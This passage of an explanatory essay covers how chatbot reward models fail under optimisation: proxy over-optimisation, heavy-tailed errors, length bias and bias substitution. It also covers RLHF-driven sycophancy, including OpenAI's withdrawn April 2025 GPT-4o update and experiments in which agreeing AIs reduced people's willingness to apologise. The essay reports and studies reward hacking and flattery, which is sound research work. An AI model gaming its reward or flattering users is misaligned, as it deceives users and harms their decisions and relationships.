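High correlations with average ratings can also hide how poorly a score predicts one person's opinion. If a score correlates at $\rho_k$ with the average of $k$ judges, and any two judges correlate at $c$, its correlation with a single judge is about

$$\rho_1 = \rho_k \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}.$$

If the individual raters' scores in the study with 15 raters correlated with one another at 0.5, the reward's correlation of 0.90 with their average would correspond to a correlation of 0.66 with a typical rater.

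More ratings can help a reward model predict average taste better, but they can't remove real differences between people. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a playful reply to a plain one, and 40% always prefer the plain one. A reward model with no information about the user must rank the two replies the same way for everyone, so it will be wrong for at least 40% of users. Petrova and colleagues found that older and younger people ranked assistants differently, which suggests that such splits are common enough to matter.

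Accuracy tests also can't detect whether a reward model exaggerates the majority's preference. A 60–40 split in favor of the playful reply corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, but a reward model that put it 5 points ahead would have the same 60% accuracy. Such exaggeration can make a policy nearly stop giving the other reply, as in the earlier example of 25 almost evenly split raters.

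## Why does a reward that agrees with people stop agreeing once a model is trained on it?

Training favours any reply that scores high, whether people would like it or the reward function overrates it. The few highest-scoring replies matter most for training, but they have very little effect on a correlation measured over a whole collection of replies.

### Picking the best of sixteen

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ replies to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Because the model doesn't change, the effect of selection is easy to calculate.

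Put the proxy score $s$ and people's judgement $h$ on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected judgement of a reply with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid s] = \rho\, s.$$

Suppose the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and people's judgement is 0.4, slightly below ADEM's 0.44. The highest of 16 independent normal scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so people's judgement of the chosen reply averages $0.4 \times 1.77 = 0.71$ above it. With 1,000 replies, these averages rise to 3.24 and 1.30. A developer who watched only the proxy would overestimate the improvement by a factor of 2.5, but the chosen replies would keep getting better as the number of candidates grew.

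*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves an equivalent result and points out that it can't explain a decline in human ratings. If those ratings fall while the proxy reward rises, either the errors aren't normally distributed or the relation between the ratings and the proxy has changed.

### A few very large errors

Suppose that one reply in 100 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that it scores the reply above every ordinary one. People find these replies average. The chance of getting at least one such reply is 15% in a sample of 16 and 92% in a sample of 256. The table shows the expected gain in human judgement, in standard deviations.

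| Errors in the proxy | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Normal, plus the overrated phrase | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Choosing from more replies now makes the result worse. A rank correlation over all the replies would barely change, because 99 in 100 are unaffected. If the large errors also varied widely in size, the reply with the largest error would usually be chosen whatever its quality, and the gain from choosing would shrink towards zero. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

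Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* how the quality of the chosen reply changes as $n$ grows, assuming the reward's errors are independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving. With somewhat heavier tails (a Laplace distribution) it levels off, and with heavy tails it falls back to the average for an unselected reply. If errors are instead largest for bad replies, the chosen reply can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normal.

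They then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of replies were correct less often than average. With Starling-7B as the reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where such problems would occur about as well as a measure of the top scores did, so accuracy tests are still useful.

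Thirty-two replies per prompt are too few, though, to show what happens in the top tenth of a percent. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 replies per problem and found a pattern suggesting that wrong answers may dominate the highest scores even though correct answers score higher on average. The difference in sample size may explain why this paper describes the problem as frequent and Gui and colleagues describe it as rare. Neither result covers conversation, where there is no correct answer to check a reply against.

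### Replies nobody compared

Best-of-n only chooses among replies the original model writes. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so it can produce replies unlike any on which researchers measured the reward's agreement with people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality largely determine the score.

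Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. It will then give higher scores to answers longer than any it was trained on, even though the extra words add nothing. The MIT bot that padded its questions to the maximum length probably went wrong in a similar way.

### How far the gain goes before it falls

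Measuring a decline directly would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. For each pair of replies, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

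They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi$ is the optimised policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the one it started from. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The average gold score $R$, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

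The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and on the method, so the two curves have different coefficients. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the best-of-n curve gives these figures:

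| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The first 16 replies give 90% of the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

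Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, perhaps because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation under the two methods.

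One printed example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Most people would surely disagree with that rating, so the gold model is also flawed. The curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the gold model that supplied its labels, but they don't include any further gap between the gold model and people.

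### What later studies found

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve applies there too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers in place of a gold score, and the curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve.

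Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7, which in best-of-n is roughly the effect of doubling $n$.

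They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, even with about a third of the labels changed at random. The evidence clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would improve it by about 40%. This experiment also used a reward model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy.

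### Length

Length is the best-studied example of a feature that training exaggerates. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found that the scores of a reward model trained on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness correlated strongly with length over 4,000 outputs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reinforcement learning made answers clearly longer in every setting it tested.

The effect can be weaker with newer models and data. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The longest answer received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

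These figures don't show how much of the extra reward is undeserved, because longer answers often contain more information. In the Chatbot Arena data that Chang and colleagues used, people picked the longer answer 65% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness by giving reward models three answers to each question: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. If the padded answer scores lower than the incorrect one, the reward model is penalising length too heavily. An older reward model favoured padding, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised it.

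A developer can also penalise length during training, but this doesn't necessarily stop over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate. Quality still declined with further training, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

### Correcting one bias and getting another

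Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a reason why such corrections can fail. Length is correlated with other features that a reward model favours, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may gain from one of those instead. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100},$$

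with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each value. The table compares the results without a penalty and with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

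In the third row, 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence gave no information about whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the model probably hadn't lost its knowledge. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. At $\lambda = 8$, 34 extra tokens lower the reward by 2.7 points, so a sentence of that length explaining why the model might be wrong would have to raise the original reward by at least that much to make up for the penalty. Few caveats improve an answer that much, since a 2.7-point lead means a 94% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so overconfidence may not be the main reason for the lost accuracy.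 A penalty this strong could have harmed the answers in other ways.

They also re-examined two published length corrections across five reward models. One reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled, but training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers to general requests, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to choose answers, some results improved and others got worse.

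Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward on existing answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can improve one starting model and harm another, because optimising for it would lead the two models to write different things. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 correction studies they surveyed had reported enough to rule out a new bias.

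### Defences and their costs

The KL penalty needs no new ratings or reward models. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, it kept the model producing conversation instead of gibberish. But Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, since the policy's gold score at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty's main drawback is that it holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

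*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting a policy's divergence from the starting model may also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model writes a worthless reply once in a million times, and the proxy scores it at 1,000 when ordinary replies score near 0. A policy that gives this reply 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, but diverges from the starting model by only about 0.08, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one and a version of Starling-7B, and found no clear sign of heavy tails in their scores. This is only moderately reassuring, because Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores is a poor guide to whether those replies are any good.

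An ensemble combines several reward models, using their average or lowest score, so that one model's error has less effect. In the first example, a correlation of 0.4 means that the variance of the proxy's errors is 5.25 times that of human judgement. Averaging four such proxies with independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.66 and the best-of-16 gain from 0.71 to 1.16. If all four shared half of their error variance, the gain would be only 0.85. Reward models trained on the same preferences probably share many errors, including any bias towards length. Running four of them also takes four times as much compute.

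Comparing replies with a fixed anchor reply helps only if it also limits how much a policy can gain. Subtracting the anchor's score from every reply to a prompt doesn't change the differences between replies, so the optimal policy stays the same. Converting a reply's lead over the anchor into a probability of winning does limit the gain. A lead of 2 points becomes 0.88 and a lead of 10 becomes almost 1, so the policy gains little by increasing its lead from 2 to 10. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the failure they describe. But the conversion has no effect on best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores.

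A binary reward gives 1 to any reply that beats the anchor and 0 to the rest. If a quarter of ordinary replies beat the anchor and the developer picks one of the winners at random, the gain in the earlier example with 256 replies and an overrated phrase would be 0.49 instead of 0.33. With normal errors, however, the gain would be 0.51 instead of 1.13, because all winners get the same reward. Neither an anchor nor a binary reward removes the underlying bias, and in the Echo-N1 experiments with a scalar reward model they only delayed the growth in length.

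Fresh labels address the problem of unfamiliar replies because people judge what the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would add 0.69. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every round has the same coefficients and that the distances from each round can be added together. Under the estimate, new reward models leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so the ordinary loss from selecting on random errors remains.

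Training a new reward model in every round is the most expensive defence, since people have to rate new replies each time. It also can't correct faults in the ratings. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, each new reward model will learn to favour sycophancy.

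## Do people's approval and engagement show that a conversation served them?

New ratings can keep a reward model in line with people's judgement, but that helps only if their judgement is the right target. Someone who rates a conversation as it ends may not yet know whether it did them any good, even though they know whether they liked it.

### Clicks, time, ratings and later outcomes

Suppose someone tells two chatbots about a quarrel with their sister that was mostly their own fault. One takes their side and the other suggests an apology. The figures below are invented but plausible.

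| Measure | Takes the user's side | Suggests an apology |
|---|---|---|
| What the user clicks | Thumbs up | Nothing |
| How long they stay | 20 messages | 6 messages |
| What they say afterwards | 6 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| How they fare a month later | Still not speaking to her | Reconciled |

Developers usually train on clicks, time spent and ratings because these arrive within minutes. They would have to contact the user again to learn about the reconciliation.

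Time is especially hard to interpret, because a long conversation can mean enjoyment or failure. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, treated length as a cost when training a system that gives bus times. The reward for a conversation of $T$ turns was

$$R = -T + 5(q - 1),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the interaction from 1 to 5, as predicted by a network that had learned from ratings of 400 real calls. A nine-turn conversation of quality 4 earns 6 points, and a 20-turn conversation of quality 5 earns nothing. A companion app that measures success by time spent would prefer the second conversation.

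In simulated conversations about complicated journeys, rewarding predicted quality instead of task success raised the share of callers who got the right information from 81% to 97% and shortened the average conversation from 11 turns to 8.9. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and in preliminary tests on restaurant enquiries, the predicted-quality reward reached 44%, compared with 99% for the task-success reward. Satisfaction is still a sensible target for this task, because callers can usually tell at once when the system has misunderstood them. People who ask for advice about a quarrel have no such immediate check.

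### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

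The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward puts a candid reply 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs data put the flattering reply 1 point ahead. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.2. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights or results for the separate changes, so it's uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

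Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, measuring thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The model's training had partly rewarded it for earning thumbs up, so doing well on thumbs clicks in the trial was weak evidence that it served people better.

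### Do raters prefer agreement?

The thumbs data came from users judging replies to their own messages, but paid raters may favour agreement too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in preference data from Anthropic, where they worked. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a reply. These estimates correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

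Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' preferences, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No feature changed the probability that raters preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. But training can magnify even a small preference. If two replies are equally likely at first and raters prefer one 56% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would give that reply about 92% of the time.

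Agreement is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The Meta researchers used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The model's grades matched human labels on about 92% of test examples. The table compares the preferred reply with the other one in three datasets. The last column covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships. It gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

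| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on invalid claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable replies weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This is good evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But excluding ties, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in the first two datasets, which is enough for training to magnify. A reward model may also learn from cases where agreement is appropriate that agreement is good in general.

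Sharma and colleagues tested whether Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human choices, favoured replies that agreed with 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

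This was a severe test, because each agreeing reply was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% probably also reflects a preference for fuller answers. Crowdworkers mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. Someone who believed a misconception would probably have chosen the agreeing reply more often.

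Choosing the best of up to 32 replies with this reward model made the system less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't be its only source.

### When agreeing scores higher than correcting

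Whether training increases sycophancy depends on how the reward model scores the replies a system might give. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure this with a reward gap (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). For a message $x$ in which the user expresses a false belief, the gap is

$$\Delta(x) = \text{average reward of agreeing replies} - \text{average reward of correcting replies}.$$

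Mild optimisation makes agreement more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative. Strong optimisation can reverse either result when a few replies have extreme scores.

The researchers took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a user's challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

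The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with another model. As $n$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. They had measured the gaps on a different model's replies, so this is good evidence that the gap predicts whether agreement will rise or fall.

The 30% to 40% covers only prompts that the researchers had built around a mistake, so it isn't the share of ordinary conversations in which a reward model prefers flattery. On most of these prompts, the reward favoured correction. Even so, sycophancy can rise overall. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and agreement leads by 0.5 points on 35% of prompts and trails by 0.5 on the rest. If all agreeing replies to a prompt score alike, and so do all correcting ones, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ gives these rates:

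| Prompts | Agreement before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores higher (35%) | 20% | 65% |
| Correction scores higher (65%) | 20% | 3% |
| All | 20% | 25% |

The overall rate goes up because agreement has more room to rise from 20% than to fall.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is dangerous. The average is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction even though raters favour agreement in most pairs.

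Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer a reply that shares it. The large gap for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, fits this conjecture. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that the conjecture is true.

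The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 on the first group of prompts would bring the rate of agreement on those prompts back to 20%. This requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training.

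### Does the model want approval or trust the claim?

One of the same researchers has since co-written a rival account. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models give too much weight to any claim in the conversation, including the user's. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly, added a statement in favour of a wrong option, and varied who had made the statement.

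The models changed their answers far more often for an expert or a reference work than for the user, though the user had more influence than a neutral third party. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly followed the source. It made little difference whether the model was told that the user or only a private grader would see its answer.

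This is fairly strong evidence that agreement on factual questions involves more than pleasing the user. Preference training could still be a cause, since it could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight. A habit of agreeing might also persist when nobody is there to please. Multiple-choice questions also can't show why a chatbot praises a bad poem or takes one side in a quarrel.

A reward that simply penalises changing an answer could produce a model that ignores good evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was correct, so a model that rarely changed its answer would have rejected correct suggestions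 too.

### Advice that people liked

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's agreement affects people in two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI's reply. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that took their side or one that didn't. The table shows how the average ratings of people whose AI took their side differed from those of people whose AI didn't.

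| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People rated the AI higher when it agreed with them, even though it left them less willing to repair the relationship. For people's own conflicts, the difference in quality ratings was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Its margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person whose AI agreed with them would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on enough such ratings would learn to prefer agreement. Participants' comments wouldn't have revealed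 the problem either, since both groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often.

The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither version gave balanced advice, so some of the difference may come from the second being too harsh. In the discussions of real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the chat, not whether they later apologised.

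The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### Warmth and accuracy

It is hard to reward a supportive tone without also rewarding agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth made models less accurate and more sycophantic. The models were trained on replies rewritten in a warmer style, and the rewriting instructions called for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, with every factual detail kept the same. If the rewritten replies followed these instructions, the rewriting added no false statements for the models to copy. The models may instead have learned that a friend who validates feelings also avoids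 contradicting people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a language-model judge. Some of the judge's rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. A rubric can probably reward empathy safely if it also gives credit for correcting the user, but developers need to check for both empathy and correction.

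### Should rewards follow approval or well-being?

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer a mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. A good therapist or mentor sometimes tells people what they don't want to hear, and a reward based on the next click discourages this. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants, but their well-being didn't improve. They add that companies have a financial reason to keep people talking, even when users would be better off talking less.

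There are also good reasons to follow users' own preferences. Someone who has just been through a break-up may want comfort for an evening, and a chatbot that insists on self-improvement would be annoying and presumptuous. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, flourishing or something else, and a company that picked one answer would be applying it to many people who never agreed to it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but also to let users choose among several personalities.

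Anderson and colleagues try to answer the charge of paternalism by making their coach mode optional. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the objection, because people often ask a friend to be blunt with them. But the people who most need a challenge may never choose the coach, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that took their side. The choice can also affect other people. After a quarrel, a sister who never gets an apology had no say in which mode her sibling chose, so concern for her isn't paternalism towards the user.

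Measuring well-being may be the harder problem. Suppose one chatbot improves people's well-being over a month by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another. An experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would compare only those two chatbots, and it would not show which of the hundreds of replies each person received had helped. A thumbs-up arrives immediately and applies to one reply, so developers are tempted to use it even when they know its faults.

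Long-term measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anderson and colleagues suggest reduced regret as one possible sign of success, but a chatbot can reduce regret by persuading people that they did nothing wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI that agreed with people made them more convinced that they were in the right. It would be harder to use flattery to improve a measure of whether two people are speaking again after a conflict, though sometimes the best outcome is that they aren't.

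## How can one test whether a reward matches human judgement?

Whether developers want a chatbot to please people or to do them lasting good, they need evidence that the reward matches that aim. A thorough test has seven steps. The early steps require few resources and can rule a reward out. The last step requires far more, but it is the only one that tests the reward on the replies that training will produce.

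### 1. State the target and the level

A developer should first write down whose judgement the reward is meant to follow, and of which quality, because that choice can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. Ji and colleagues tested FED, which scores a conversation by how much more probability a language model assigns to certain positive remarks than to certain negative ones as the next message. Across their ten chatbots, one version of FED correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings for avoiding repetition and at −0.34 with their ratings for fun.

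A similar gap appears in *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools over several turns. Ranking the assistants by dialogue quality gave a very different order from ranking them by completed requests ($\rho = 0.23$).

Agreement with human judgement can depend on whether a test compares overall verdicts or separate qualities, as well as on which quality it compares. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), a language-model judge picked the same overall winner as human experts in 39 of 40 pairs. But it matched them on only 75% of the 200 decisions about separate qualities, and on one of those, the quality of a plan, it did no better than chance. Small errors on separate qualities can cancel out in an overall verdict, much as errors on single replies cancel out in a system's average.

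The most relevant test of a reward that scores single replies is how often it picks the reply people prefer among several answers to the same message, because training compares replies in the same way. Testing a reward that scores whole conversations requires human ratings of whole conversations.

### 2. Collect ratings and measure how well people agree

The best raters are usually people who have just had the conversation, as in the method of Ji and colleagues. They shouldn't see the reward's scores. In a pilot study for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), five annotators rated 59 replies with a language-model judge's scores visible on the screen. For three of the nine chatbots, the judge's empathy scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.96 to 0.99. The paper acknowledges that the annotators may have anchored on the judge's scores. The sample was also small, with fewer than seven replies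 per chatbot on average.

The next task is to find the agreement ceiling, which is how well the raters agree with one another. For verdicts such as pass or fail, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If two raters each pass 80% of replies, they will agree on 68% by chance. Agreement on 80% of replies therefore gives a kappa of only 0.38.

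In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), 12 people rated 37 conversations, with an average kappa of 0.65 between them. The best language-model judges reached 0.68 with the same people. This sounds as if the judges could do no better, but "ceiling" is a misleading name. Suppose each rating is a shared judgement plus a personal error, and two raters correlate at $c$. A score that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with the average of $k$ raters at

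$$\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1 + (k-1)c}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of 0.71 with a single rater and 0.91 with the average of five. If kappa behaved like a correlation in the in-car study, a perfect judge would have reached about 0.81 there. A score that matches human agreement is about as good as one more rater, and a single rater can be quite unreliable.

Participants' ratings are hard to check because only one person had each conversation. A developer can ask the same person again a few days later, or repeat the whole study with new people to see whether the averages are stable. Outside readers can also rate the transcripts, though they may agree with each other more or less than participants would.

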